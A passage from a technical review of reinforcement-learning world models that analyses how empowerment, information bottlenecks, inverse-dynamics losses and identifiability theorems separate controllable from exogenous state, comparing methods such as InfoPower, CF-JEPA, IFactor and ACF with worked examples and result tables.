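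| Q-learning | $\sqrt{H^5 S_\xi S_e A n}$ | $\sqrt{H^5 S_\xi n}$ |

In the trading test, $\sqrt{S_e A}$ is 101, so the bound for Q-learning shrinks by a factor of about 100. All four bounds assume a fully observed state, finitely many states, and a known reward function. The bounds on the right also assume that the agent knows the controllable dynamics exactly, so part of the improvement comes from giving the agent information that the ordinary methods must learn.

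Maran and colleagues' lower bound, of order $\sqrt{S_\xi n}$, matches the upper bounds in the number of exogenous states and episodes, but not in the episode length $H$. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a lower bound of order $H\sqrt{rn}$ in a closely related setting with $2r+1$ exogenous states, which suggests that at least one factor of $H$ is also unavoidable.

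In the trading test, with 1,000 possible prices, the new version of Q-learning nearly reached its final performance within 10 to 100 episodes, while ordinary Q-learning improved slowly. PPO reached a similar return but was unstable during training. As the model requires, the simulated market never reacted to the agent's trades. A large investor whose sales push the price down would violate this assumption, unless the effect could be counted in the reward as a trading cost.

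## Which training signals favour what the agent controls?

AC-State and ACDF find the controllable state by predicting actions, with guarantees that assume finitely many states. Methods for continuous control from images use similar signals without such guarantees. Two ideas from information theory help explain what information a latent state trained with these signals keeps. Empowerment measures how strongly actions affect what happens next, and the information bottleneck limits how much information the latent state can hold.

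### Empowerment with two bits

Empowerment is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about later states. For the next state, it is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_\pi I(A_t; S_{t+1} \mid S_t = s) = \max_\pi \big[H(A_t \mid s) - H(A_t \mid s, S_{t+1})\big],$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. The difference is large when the agent varies its actions and the next state makes clear which one it took. Engineers would call this the capacity of a channel that has the action as its input and the next state as its output.

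Suppose a robot's world consists of a lamp and one television pixel, each either on or off. One action turns the lamp on and the other turns it off, while a fair coin sets the pixel at every step. If the robot picks both actions equally often, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about its action, and observing the lamp removes all of it, so the next state provides 1 bit of information about the action. No other policy does better, so the empowerment is 1 bit, although the next state can contain 2. A robot that turns the lamp on 90 per cent of the time gets only 0.47 bits. If the lamp ended up in the wrong state one time in ten, the empowerment would fall to 0.53 bits.

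Suppose an encoder has room for only one bit. Storing the lamp preserves all the information about the action, while storing the pixel preserves none. An objective that only maximises information about the image does not favour the lamp. If the robot usually leaves the lamp on, this objective favours the pixel, because the pixel varies more.

An encoder with room for two bits has an empowerment score of 1 bit whether it stores both the lamp and the pixel or the lamp alone. Empowerment therefore favours the lamp over the pixel but does not penalise storing the pixel as well.

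### What a bottleneck removes

The information bottleneck does give a reason to drop things. An encoder turns an input $X$ into a code $Z$ that should help to predict a target $Y$, and training maximises

$$I(Z; Y) - \beta I(X; Z).$$

Each bit of information that the code keeps about the input carries a penalty of $\beta$, so the code drops whatever doesn't improve the prediction of $Y$ enough to offset that penalty.

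The choice of $Y$ determines what the code drops. If $Y$ is the next image, the bottleneck removes the coin-flip pixel, because its present value doesn't help to predict its next one. But if the pixel keeps its value with probability 0.95, as part of a slow film might, its present value provides 0.71 bits of information about the next. It is then worth storing whenever $\beta$ is below 0.71. If the robot acts at random, the lamp's present state doesn't help to predict its next state, so the bottleneck drops the lamp and keeps the film. Rakelly and colleagues' gripper disappeared from a representation for the same reason.

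### InfoPower

Bharadhwaj, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Information Prioritization through Empowerment in Visual Model-Based RL*, combine a small latent state with an empowerment term, so that limited capacity goes to controllable factors first. Their method, InfoPower, has no image decoder. It maximises the information that the latent state $Z_t$ holds about the image $O_t$, subject to a constraint:

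$$\max \sum_t I(O_t; Z_t) \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_t \big[I(A_{t-1}; Z_t \mid Z_{t-1}) + I(R_t; Z_t) - I(O_t; Z_t \mid Z_{t-1}, A_{t-1})\big] \ge c_0.$$

The brackets contain the empowerment term, the information about the current reward $R_t$, and a penalty for whatever the image adds to $Z_t$ beyond the model's own prediction. The penalty is Dreamer's KL term and acts as a bottleneck. While the sum is below $c_0$, training gradually raises the weight on all three terms.

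An inverse dynamics model $q$ makes the empowerment term computable, because

$$I(A_{t-1}; Z_t \mid Z_{t-1}) \ge \mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(a_{t-1} \mid z_t, z_{t-1})\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[H(\pi(\cdot \mid z_{t-1}))\big].$$

The bound improves when the model predicts actions more accurately or when the policy varies its actions more. InfoPower also adds $\ln q$ to the policy's reward, which encourages the agent to take actions with recognisable effects. Returns were lower without this bonus, most clearly in the first 200,000 steps of tasks with sparse rewards.

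Bharadhwaj and colleagues argue that maximising the empowerment term provably recovers the controllable part of the state. Their proof shows that an encoder that keeps exactly this part reaches the maximum, but in the lamp example, an encoder that also keeps the pixel reaches it too. The theorem therefore supports prioritising controllable factors when the encoder has limited capacity, but it doesn't guarantee that the encoder drops other factors.

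The experiments put colour videos behind Control Suite robots and changed the video every 50 steps. One in three videos showed a similar robot moving behind the real one. InfoPower learned faster than Dreamer, Task Informed Abstractions, DBC and DeepMDP in the main comparison. On Walker Stand, enlarging the video from a quarter of the image to all of it lowered InfoPower's return only from 650 to 624, compared with 590 to 485 for a version of Dreamer with a contrastive loss and 240 to 157 for Dreamer itself.

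An ablation on the same task gives a less clear picture of where the gain comes from. InfoPower can estimate the information about the image with either of two formulas, known as NCE and NWJ. These are the returns after a million steps with full-size video:

| Estimate of image information | Without empowerment | With empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| NCE | 485 ± 86 | 481 ± 30 |
| NWJ | 480 ± 93 | 624 ± 80 |

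On this task, empowerment helped considerably with NWJ but made no difference to the final return with NCE. The empowerment term was not sufficient alone, since the return was 367 with only the inverse dynamics term and no image term.

The hardest backgrounds showed only a shifted copy of the robot, which moved like the real one but did not respond to the agent's commands. InfoPower scored 278 on Walker Walk and 207 on Cheetah Run, compared with at most 164 and 115 for the other methods. A control signal should help with this kind of distractor, and the relative gain is large. But InfoPower scored 980 and 810 on the same tasks with plain backgrounds, so the distractor still removed most of its score. With the greyscale driving videos from earlier work as backgrounds, InfoPower scored about the same as Task Informed Abstractions on most tasks.

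### Denoised Predictive Imagination

Dave and Rueckert (2024), in *Denoised Predictive Imagination*, start from a bottleneck between past and future. Their objective minimises the information that latent states hold about past observations and maximises the information they hold about future ones. One part of it maximises $I(Z_{t+1}, A_t; Z_t)$, which splits into

$$I(Z_t; Z_{t+1}) + I(Z_t; A_t \mid Z_{t+1}).$$

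Dave and Rueckert equate the second term with InfoPower's empowerment term. The terms differ slightly because InfoPower conditions on the earlier latent state instead of the later one, but both improve when an inverse dynamics model can identify the action. In their method, though, the preference for controllable factors is only one part of a general preference for predictability, and a film can also be predictable. Their method also keeps an image decoder, which InfoPower does not use.

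The tests of Denoised Predictive Imagination used colour videos that the agent hadn't seen in training. Over three runs, it scored 263 on Cheetah Run, 454 on Walker Walk and 658 on Cartpole Swingup, while the best of nine other methods scored 122, 250 and 181. Denoised MDPs scored 71 on Cheetah Run, compared with 431 with greyscale video in their own setting. With sparse rewards, Denoised Predictive Imagination largely failed as well. Its score of 332 ± 576 on Cup Catch came from episodes that happened to start in a favourable position. The comparison didn't include InfoPower, so it can't show which of the two information objectives works better.

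### Predicting latent states without a decoder

Several world models from 2026 predict the latent state of the next image instead of reconstructing its pixels. This design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), shares a weakness with ACDF's forward model. The encoder can make every prediction correct by giving every image the same latent state. Researchers call this representation collapse, and the method used to prevent it affects what information the model keeps.

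*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) prevents collapse by pushing the latent states towards a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction. Its regulariser, SIGReg, projects a batch of latent states onto 1,024 random directions and tests whether each projection looks normal, which a collapsed encoder fails. But the test only requires the latent states to vary, and that variation can come from a moving background just as well as from a robot arm.

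Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, replace SIGReg with an inverse dynamics loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda \|\hat a_t - a_t\|^2.$$

A collapsed encoder could then do no better than predict the average action. In a simple test, the agent moved one dot while another moved at random. Almost all the variation in the 64-number latent state lay along two directions, matching the two coordinates of the controlled dot. In a similar test with a rotating triangle, a decoder trained afterwards drew a sharp triangle when the agent controlled the rotation, but a blob averaged over all angles when the triangle turned by itself.

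Ivashkov and colleagues explain that the random dot doesn't help recover the action and is also unpredictable, so storing it would only increase the prediction loss. This reasoning is weaker for a predictable distractor, such as a film that the model can forecast exactly. Storing the film adds nothing to the prediction loss, so minimising that loss doesn't push the encoder to drop it.

### How CF-JEPA divides the latent state

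*CF-JEPA*, from October 2026, builds on LeWorldModel. Its controllable block $z^c$ and uncontrollable block $z^u$ have separate predictors, and only the first receives the action:

$$\hat z^c_{t+1} = g(z^c_t, a_t), \qquad \hat z^u_{t+1} = h(z^u_t).$$

Training combines four losses in a weighted sum:

$$L_{\text{pred}} + \alpha L_{\text{act}} + \beta L_{\text{hide}} + \gamma L_{\text{spread}}.$$

- $L_{\text{pred}}$, the prediction loss, is the squared error over both blocks.
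- $L_{\text{act}}$, the inverse dynamics loss, is the error of a small network that infers the action from $z^c_t$ and $z^c_{t+1}$.
- $L_{\text{hide}}$, the adversarial loss, is the error of another network that infers the action from $z^u_t$ and $z^u_{t+1}$. To make the encoder hide the action, a gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the signal that passes back to it.
- $L_{\text{spread}}$ is LeWorldModel's SIGReg loss.

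A robot arm belongs in $z^c$. If $z^u$ encoded the arm, it would reveal the action, and the predictor $h$ would need the motor command to predict the arm's movements. A passing rectangle fits in $z^u$ because it moves independently of the action. But no loss directly penalizes $z^c$ for storing the rectangle too, so whether $z^c$ excludes it depends on how the losses are balanced. The weight $\alpha$ was 3 or 10 depending on the task, while $\beta$ and $\gamma$ stayed fixed.

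To act, the agent encodes a goal image, samples 300 action sequences, and refines them over 30 rounds. It favours sequences whose predicted $z^c$ stays close to the goal's, and ignores $z^u$. A traffic light would end up in $z^u$, so this planner suits only tasks in which the agent can ignore everything it doesn't control.

### Results with and without distractors

The comparison covers four tasks: moving a two-jointed arm (Reacher), pushing a block (PushT), moving a cube with a robot arm (OGBench Cube), and walking between two rooms (TwoRoom). The distractors are coloured rectangles that slide along the edges of the image without covering the task. All models trained with the same number of rectangles as in their test, so the results don't measure robustness to unfamiliar distractors. The table lists the share of trials in which the agent reached the goal:

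| Task | Rectangles | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | none | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Reacher | 2 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| PushT | none | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| PushT | 2 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| OGBench Cube | none | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| OGBench Cube | 2 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| TwoRoom | none | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| TwoRoom | 2 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

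The clean-scene figures for the two older models come from their own papers, so small differences in those rows mean little. For example, Ivashkov and colleagues measured 0.59 on OGBench Cube for a SIGReg model much like LeWorldModel, which has 0.74 here. LeWorldModel's lead on clean Reacher and PushT is larger and probably real. *CF-JEPA* attributes this lead to the inverse dynamics loss, which uses some of the latent state to describe the agent's movement.

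With two rectangles, adding an inverse dynamics loss in place of SIGReg was enough on every task except Reacher. The arm in Reacher is thin and covers few pixels, which may be why the Sensorimotor World Model collapsed there. The participation ratio, a measure of how many directions the latent states vary in, supports this diagnosis. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction, the ratio is

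$$\frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

This measure equals 1 if all the variation lies along one line. On Reacher, adding two rectangles reduced it from 48.2 to 2.2 for LeWorldModel, from 3.7 to 1.0 for the Sensorimotor World Model, and from 42.3 to 12.9 for *CF-JEPA*. A decoder trained afterwards could redraw the arm from *CF-JEPA*'s $z^c$, but not from the latent states of the other two models.

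*CF-JEPA* did better on PushT with distractors than without them. The proposed explanation is that SIGReg requires both $z^c$ and $z^u$ to hold information. The clean scene contains nothing uncontrollable, so useful information may spill into $z^u$, where the planner can't use it. In support of this, the position and angle of the pushed block were easier to read from $z^c$ after training with distractor rectangles, and the model trained that way also scored 0.87 in the clean scene. Fixing the sizes of $z^c$ and $z^u$ in advance can therefore hurt performance when a scene has little to discard.

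More rectangles widened the gap on two tasks:

| Task | Rectangles | Sensorimotor World Model | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 16 | 0.36 ± 0.36 | 0.76 ± 0.00 |
| PushT | 32 | 0.57 ± 0.01 | 0.68 ± 0.06 |
| PushT | 64 | 0.27 ± 0.25 | 0.57 ± 0.01 |
| TwoRoom | 8 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.97 ± 0.01 |
| TwoRoom | 16 | 0.60 ± 0.28 | 0.94 ± 0.00 |
| TwoRoom | 32 | 0.46 ± 0.12 | 0.82 ± 0.00 |
| OGBench Cube | 64 | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.73 ± 0.01 |
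| OGBench Cube | 128 | 0.73 ± 0.05 | 0.70 ± 0.02 |

The large spreads arose because the Sensorimotor World Model collapsed in some runs but not others. *CF-JEPA* never collapsed. It isn't clear how much of this stability comes from dividing the latent state, because *CF-JEPA* also uses SIGReg, which the Sensorimotor World Model lacks. A model with SIGReg and an inverse dynamics loss on an undivided latent state would separate the two effects, but the comparison doesn't include one.

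### A task that hardly needs its camera

Distractors had almost no effect on success in OGBench Cube because the agent needs to read the goal image but not the current one. Its actions specify where the robot's hand should go, and a built-in solver works out the joint movements. Success stayed the same when the researchers covered the whole scene or turned the camera away from the robot. High scores on this task therefore show only that the encoding of the goal remained usable.

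A further test removed this shortcut. A simulated arm had to move a cube it was already holding to a goal position, and the actions set the joint positions directly, so the agent had to see the arm. With 16 rectangles and a tolerance of 6 centimetres, *CF-JEPA* succeeded in 83 per cent of trials, the Sensorimotor World Model in 79 per cent and LeWorldModel in 55 per cent. At 2 centimetres, the figures were 35, 22 and 21 per cent. *CF-JEPA*'s 13-point lead at the stricter tolerance is about the size of its 12-point spread over three runs, so it is suggestive at best.

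### Noise that the agent triggers

The agent's actions don't affect the rectangles, the random dot or the videos. A distractor that responds to actions is harder to filter out, and Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) built several in *CIG* to study exploration. In two grid worlds, the visible floor changes to new random colours whenever the agent uses the "drop" action, which has no effect on the task. In a maze for a four-legged robot, the walls change colour when one component of the action passes a threshold. The agent controls when the colours change but can't influence or predict which ones appear. Hutson and colleagues' coloured squares also responded to the agent, but a model could learn to predict them exactly.

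Suppose a floor has eight possible colours. One action sets the colour to one of the eight at random, and the other leaves it alone. If the agent uses both equally often, comparing the colour before and after gives 0.72 of the 1 bit needed to identify the action. The empowerment term therefore rewards an encoder for storing the colour, even though it is useless. This incentive is strongest when the action has no other visible effect, as with "drop", because the colour is then the only evidence that the agent used it.

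In *CF-JEPA*, the adversarial loss would push this colour out of $z^u$, and the inverse dynamics loss would pull it into $z^c$. The prediction loss would oppose storing it in either block because the new colour is unpredictable, so the outcome would depend on how the losses are weighted. The argument for why the Sensorimotor World Model ignores a random dot also fails here, since it requires the dot to be independent of the action. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge the related risk that, if a biased policy collected the data, something uncontrollable can correlate with the action and end up in the latent state.

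The exploration results fit this analysis. ICM, one of the methods Joseph and colleagues tested, learns features by inverse dynamics and rewards the agent when ICM fails to predict them. These features filter out noise that is independent of the action, but not noise that the action triggers. With action-triggered noise, ICM and four other methods almost never solved the three grid worlds. In the robot maze, ICM hardly got beyond its starting area, although it had explored the clean version reasonably well.

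CIG and an older method, Plan2Explore, kept exploring because they measure novelty differently. Both train five predictors on the same data and reward the agent for reaching situations where their predictions differ. On pure noise, all five learn to predict the same average, so the differences disappear. This removes the noise from the exploration reward but not from the latent state. The world model in these experiments, DreamerV2, still had to reconstruct the coloured floors and walls.

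Under the causal definitions, it is correct to classify the triggered colour as controllable, because an arrow runs from the action to the colour. No arrow runs from the colour to the reward, so it belongs with the music in the car and the loose blocks on the desk, and an encoder needs information about reward to identify it as irrelevant. InfoPower's reward term doesn't help, because it encourages the encoder to add reward-relevant information but never penalises information that is irrelevant to reward. IFactor and the ASR method do penalise such information in the part of the state that the policy reads.

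## When do the data determine the hidden factors?

Actions and rewards help to sort hidden factors only if the data determine those factors. Sometimes two different sets of hidden factors would produce exactly the same images, actions and rewards, and then no amount of data can show which set is right. Hidden factors are identifiable if every model that perfectly fits the data recovers them, apart from some stated ambiguity such as their order or scale.

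The normal distribution gives a simple example of failure. Suppose the position of a robot arm, $z_1$, and the brightness of a film behind it, $z_2$, are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Define two new variables:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

This rotates the plane of possible states by 45 degrees. The distribution of states is circularly symmetric, so the rotation doesn't change it, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are again independent and normal with variance 1. A decoder can compute $z_1$ and $z_2$ from them and produce exactly the same images. But an agent that drops $u_2$ loses half its information about the arm.

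Video sometimes resolves this ambiguity. If the arm keeps 0.9 of its value from one step to the next and the film keeps 0.5, then $u_1$ has a correlation of −0.2 with $u_2$ at the previous step. Requiring each variable to evolve separately therefore rules out the rotation. But if both keep the same fraction, the rotated variables also evolve separately, so the video doesn't help rule it out.

### Single variables, blocks and linear maps

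Guarantees differ in how much ambiguity they leave. Take two joint angles, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and a background brightness, $e$:

| Guarantee | Ambiguity that remains | A result it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Single variables | order, and an invertible change to each variable | $2c_2,\ c_1^3,\ -e$ |
| Blocks | any invertible change within each group | $(c_1 + c_2^3,\ c_2)$ and $e$ |
| Linear | any invertible linear mixture | $c_1 + e,\ c_2 - e,\ e$ |

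Recovering each variable individually implies recovering the blocks. A linear guarantee neither implies a block-wise guarantee nor follows from one, because it rules out nonlinear distortions but allows the recovered joint variables to be mixed with background variables.

*Rethinking State Disentanglement in Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2024) questions whether any of this separation is needed, since the best policy requires the state only up to an invertible map. This holds for a policy that reads the whole latent state, but an agent that discards a group of factors also loses any information about the other factors that has leaked into that group.

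### Adding the background to the arm

Let $c$ be the arm's position and $e$ the brightness of the background:

$$c_t = c_{t-1} + a_{t-1} + n_t, \qquad e_t = \varphi(e_{t-1}) + w_t.$$

The action $a$ moves the arm, $\varphi$ is the rule by which the background changes, and $n$ and $w$ are independent noise. Now replace $c$ by $m = c + e$ and keep $e$ as it is. Nothing is lost, since $c = m - e$. The new variable follows

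$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \varphi(e_{t-1}) - e_{t-1} + a_{t-1} + n_t + w_t.$$

$m$ responds to the action just as $c$ did, and $e$ still doesn't. A test that checks only which variables respond to actions therefore can't distinguish the pair $m$ and $e$ from the pair $c$ and $e$.

The mistake matters for a planner that uses only the controllable group, such as the one in *CF-JEPA*. If the background is now 3 units brighter than in the goal image, matching $m$ to its goal value leaves the arm 3 units from the right place.

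Random noise in the background makes the mixture detectable. Given the previous state and the action, $c_t$ and $e_t$ are independent, but $m_t$ and $e_t$ share the noise $w_t$. If $n$ and $w$ both have variance 1, the correlation between $m_t$ and $e_t$ is $1/\sqrt 2$, or about 0.71. A model that requires its groups to be independent given the past cannot reproduce this correlation, so it fits worse with $m$ than with $c$.

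If the background changes by a fixed rule, $w_t$ is always zero and so is the correlation. Given the past, $e_t$ is a known constant, so adding it to $c_t$ cannot be detected. This applies to the ball in Reacher and the scanned rooms in Realistic ManiSkill, which stay fixed during an episode. If $e$ is subtracted instead, $m = c - e$ could be the arm's offset from the ball, which is useful but misleadingly labeled.

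An exogenous block MDP rules out these mixtures even without noise, because its two parts start and evolve independently. IFactor's reward-relevant groups can influence each other, so the same argument doesn't rule out mixtures between them.

### IFactor's theorem

Liu and colleagues claim block-wise identifiability for all four of IFactor's groups. Each estimated group should be an invertible function of the corresponding true group and of nothing else. They treat the image $o_t$ and the future return $R_t$ as joint outputs of one function:

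$$[o_t, R_t] = f(s^r_t, s^{\bar r}_t, \eta_t), \qquad o_t = f_1(s^r_t, s^{\bar r}_t), \qquad R_t = f_2(s^r_t, \eta_t),$$

where $\eta_t$ stands for everything else that affects the return, such as later chance events.

The theorem first assumes that $f$ is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so the image and return together determine every latent variable and $\eta$. The reward function need not be invertible by itself. But the return is a single number and $\eta$ already accounts for part of it, so in practice the image has to reveal all the latent variables, which it would not do if an arm were hidden behind the television.

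The second assumption concerns the Jacobian of $f$, the table of derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in each latent variable on each output. As the state varies, each row of the table must point in enough different directions to span all the variables that affect that output. (A further condition ties the zeros in the learned model's table to those in the true one.)

Suppose one pixel's brightness is $c \times e$. Its derivatives with respect to $c$ and $e$ are $(e, c)$. These equal $(1, 0)$ when $c = 0$ and $e = 1$, and $(0, 1)$ when $c = 1$ and $e = 0$, so this row of the Jacobian spans both directions across states. If the brightness is $2c + e$, the derivatives are $(2, 1)$ in every state, so the row spans only one direction. A linear map therefore fails the spanning condition whenever an output depends on more than one latent variable.

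If the return is $2c + e$ plus noise, both variables are relevant to reward, but the single number $2c + e$ predicts the return as well as the two together. A model could store that number as its only reward-relevant variable and put $e$ in the group to discard. When the derivatives vary, no fixed combination can replace both variables.

The proof first separates the controllable variables from the rest, then the reward-relevant variables from the rest, and obtains the four groups from the overlaps. The mixing example shows a gap in the first step. Liu and colleagues argue that the true controllable variables cannot depend on the estimated uncontrollable ones, because the action changes the distribution of the controllable variables but not that of the others. This premise holds when $m$ is the estimated controllable variable and $e$ is the estimated uncontrollable one. But $c = m - e$, so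 the derivative of $c$ with respect to $e$ at fixed $m$ is −1, while the proof requires 0.

The premise does support the reverse claim, that no part of $c$ can be in the estimated uncontrollable group, because that group would then respond to actions. So the exogenous variable is recovered, but the controllable one need not be. Noise in $e$, together with independence between groups given the past, would exclude a mixture of $c$ and $e$ in the estimated controllable group, but the first step of the proof uses neither condition. The theorem's two numbered assumptions allow $e$ to be deterministic.

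This error doesn't harm IFactor's own policy. If both variables matter to reward, the policy takes both as input and can recover $c$, and if neither matters, it uses neither. The error affects what the labels mean, and it would affect any agent that kept only the controllable group.

### Synthetic tests of the theorem

Liu and colleagues tested recovery on 100,000 artificial data points with eight latent variables, two in each group. Random neural networks generated the observations, rewards and transitions, and one of five actions occurred at each step. They then used regression to predict each true group from each estimated group, and each estimated group from each true one. They scored each prediction by $R^2$, the share of the variation it explains. A score of 1 in both directions suggests a one-to-one match between the two groups.

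IFactor's matching groups scored between 0.97 and 1.00. Groups that should not match mostly scored near 0, and none scored above 0.25. Denoised MDPs averaged 0.34 in one direction and 0.37 in the other, and five general methods for separating latent variables averaged between 0.16 and 0.26.

IFactor's results are strong, but the data came from exactly the structure its model assumes, while the other methods assume different structures. Every group also contained random noise, so the tests cover only the favourable version of the mixing example, not the deterministic one.

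The modified Cartpole task, with its extra pole and green light, is closer to a real problem. The estimates separated relevant from irrelevant variables more clearly than controllable from uncontrollable ones. When the researchers predicted the estimates from the true values, the controllable reward-relevant group (the cart's position) scored 0.74 and the uncontrollable one (the pole's angle) scored 0.80. The true values of each group also explained more than half the variation in the other group's estimate. When the researchers treated the two as a single reward-relevant group, the score rose to 0.93. Some of the overlap may reflect a real correlation between cart and pole, but the pattern is what one would expect from the theory in a simulator with nearly deterministic physics.

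### Comparing an action with doing nothing

In *From Pixels to Factors*, Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2026) aim to recover individual controllable variables. Their example is a lamp with one switch for power and another for colour. Either property may occasionally change without its switch being pressed. Comparing what happens after pressing the power switch with what happens after pressing nothing isolates the power, and the same comparison for the colour switch isolates the colour.

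Their method, action-controllable factorization (ACF), needs an action $a_0$ that does nothing. For any other action $a$ that affects only variable $j$, it uses the ratio

$$\frac{T(x' \mid x, a)}{T(x' \mid x, a_0)} = \frac{T(s'_j \mid s, a)}{T(s'_j \mid s, a_0)}.$$

The left side contains probabilities of observations, which the agent can estimate. The unknown process that generates the image scales the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so its effect cancels. The terms for variables that the action does not affect also cancel, so the ratio depends on the next state only through $s'_j$.

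ACF scores the possible next values of each latent variable with a separate function and adds the scores to predict the whole next state. For each action, a classifier built from these scores learns to recognise transitions that the action caused. Two further losses, for predicting the next latent state and the last action, preserve the information the agent needs about its actions' effects.

The theorem guarantees recovery of every controllable variable, up to order and an invertible change to each, under four conditions:

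- The observation function is smooth and invertible, and the state space is connected.
- Some action changes each variable in a way that differs clearly from its natural behaviour.
- The learned scores match the true transition probabilities.
- In the learned latent state, each action changes the score of at most one variable.

The last condition concerns the result of training, and Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues only conjecture that training with their loss satisfies it. The condition rules out the mixing example when the background is noisy, because the ratio for moving the arm then depends on $m' - e'$, which involves two latent variables. The theorem does not cover a deterministic background because it uses probability densities throughout.

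The researchers tested ACF on images of four small worlds. The table shows the mean $R^2$ between each true factor and its matching latent variable, corrected for what the other true factors already predict. Generalized contrastive learning is a general method for separating latent variables. Mechanism sparsity fits one sparse causal graph for all states. Markov abstraction predicts transitions and actions but is not designed to separate factors.

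| World | ACF | Contrastive learning | Mechanism sparsity | Markov abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid2D | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| FourRooms | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Taxi | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| DoorKey | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

The largest lead is in FourRooms, where the effect of moving forward depends on which way the agent faces, so no single sparse graph describes all states. In Taxi, a passenger moves with the taxi while riding in it, so one action changes two factors, which breaks the fourth condition. DoorKey includes a door position that the agent can't control, so one shouldn't expect a perfect score there. Even so, one of ACF's latent variables typically explained about 0.71 of a factor it should not have contained.

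The ratio's contribution is less clear. In DoorKey, removing the ratio loss lowered the score from 0.57 to 0.51, a difference within the uncertainty of five runs, while removing the forward prediction loss lowered it to 0.20. The separation was still useful for planning in Taxi, where models built on ACF earned higher returns than all others except those built on the hand-designed state.

The method assumes that an action's effect is visible one step later, as does IFactor's definition of "controllable". Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues list delayed effects as a limitation and note that they are common in continuous control.

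### Recovery up to a rotation

The strongest recent results for decoder-free world models determine the hidden factors only up to the rotation described at the start, as did Huang and colleagues' earlier result for linear ASR models. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies the training method that LeWorldModel builds on, which pulls the latent states of successive images together and forces their overall distribution to be normal.

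Klindt and colleagues assume independent, normally distributed latent variables that each keep a fraction $\rho$ of their value at every step. A linear feature has a correlation of $\rho$ from one step to the next, a purely quadratic one $\rho^2$ and a cubic one $\rho^3$. With $\rho = 0.9$, these are 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73. Any curvature in the encoder makes successive latent states less alike, so the best encoder is linear, and the normality requirement restricts it to a rotation or reflection. They also prove a converse, that among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and a stable distribution, only normally distributed ones have this guarantee.

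That analysis leaves out actions, which Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) include in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*. Their dynamics are $z_{t+1} = Az_t + Ba_t + \xi_t$, where the states, actions and noise $\xi$ are all normally distributed. The observations may be any invertible function of the state. They prove that the best encoder and predictor recover the state and its response to actions, both up to the same rotation or reflection, if two margins are positive.

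The first margin compares how predictable different features are. Let $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest shares of variance that the previous state and action can predict, over all directions in the latent state. The guarantee requires $\lambda_{\min} > \lambda_{\max}^2$. Suppose these shares are 0.8 for the arm and 0.95 for a smooth film. Since $0.95^2$ is about 0.90, a nonlinear function of the film could be more predictable than the arm, and the guarantee does not hold. In the experiments, accuracy changed smoothly as the margin passed through zero, so the condition, though sufficient, is apparently not necessary.

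The second margin is how much actions still vary once the state is known. Suppose the true rule is $z' = 0.5z + 0.3a$ plus noise, and the recorded operator always chooses $a = z$. The data then show only $z' = 0.8z$ plus noise, so a model in which actions have no effect fits perfectly.

A little variation in the actions is enough for identifiability in principle but may not give accurate predictions. If the part of the action that the state doesn't determine has variance $\sigma^2$, a model with excess error $\delta$ on the recorded actions can have an error of $\delta/\sigma^2$ on freely varied actions, which is 100 times as large when $\sigma = 0.1$. In the experiments, models trained on data without such variation predicted the recorded behaviour well, but planners that used them ended far from their goals.

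In this linear setting, an agent may still be able to find the two groups despite the rotation. The exogenous group consists of the directions of the latent state that no action ever affects, which the agent can identify from the learned predictor. The controllable group then consists of the directions uncorrelated with the exogenous group, which excludes $c + e$ because it correlates with $e$. This extra step is not part of the theorem and works only if the true groups are uncorrelated, which would not hold if, for example, rain slowed a car down.

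### Using sparse links to undo the mixing

*From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) aims to recover only the latent variables that matter to a task. It assumes that the observation function is invertible and that the derivatives of the function linking latent variables to tasks have the kind of variation required by IFactor's second assumption. Without further constraints, a model that fits the data links each task to at least as many latent variables as the true model does. If training also keeps the number of links from exceeding the true number, the estimated task-relevant variables are an invertible function of the true ones alone.

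Suppose the task depends on the arm $c$ and not on the background $e$. The true model then has one link, from $c$ to the task. If $m = c + e$ replaces $c$, the task depends on $m - e$ and the model needs two links, so a preference for few links rejects the mixture even if the background is deterministic. But this preference doesn't keep the arm out of the discarded group. The pair $c$ and $c + e$ also has one link, and its "irrelevant" variable, $c + e$, contains the arm. The agent loses nothing from this as long as it keeps the relevant group.

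The proof requires the learned model to have no more links than the true one, but the true number is unknown in practice, so Zheng and colleagues add a penalty that favours few links. In artificial data where a fifth of the latent variables were relevant, this method recovered most of the relevant information and little of the rest. Their tasks depend on the state through the agent's actions, so the theorem doesn't transfer directly to a reward that depends on the state itself.

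*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse links between latent variables and pixels to recover individual variables. The method starts from a latent state that is correct up to a rotation, then searches for the rotation with the fewest links. If the arm affects pixels 1 and 2 and the film affects pixels 3 and 4, there are four links. After a 45-degree rotation, each new variable affects all four pixels, so there are eight links.

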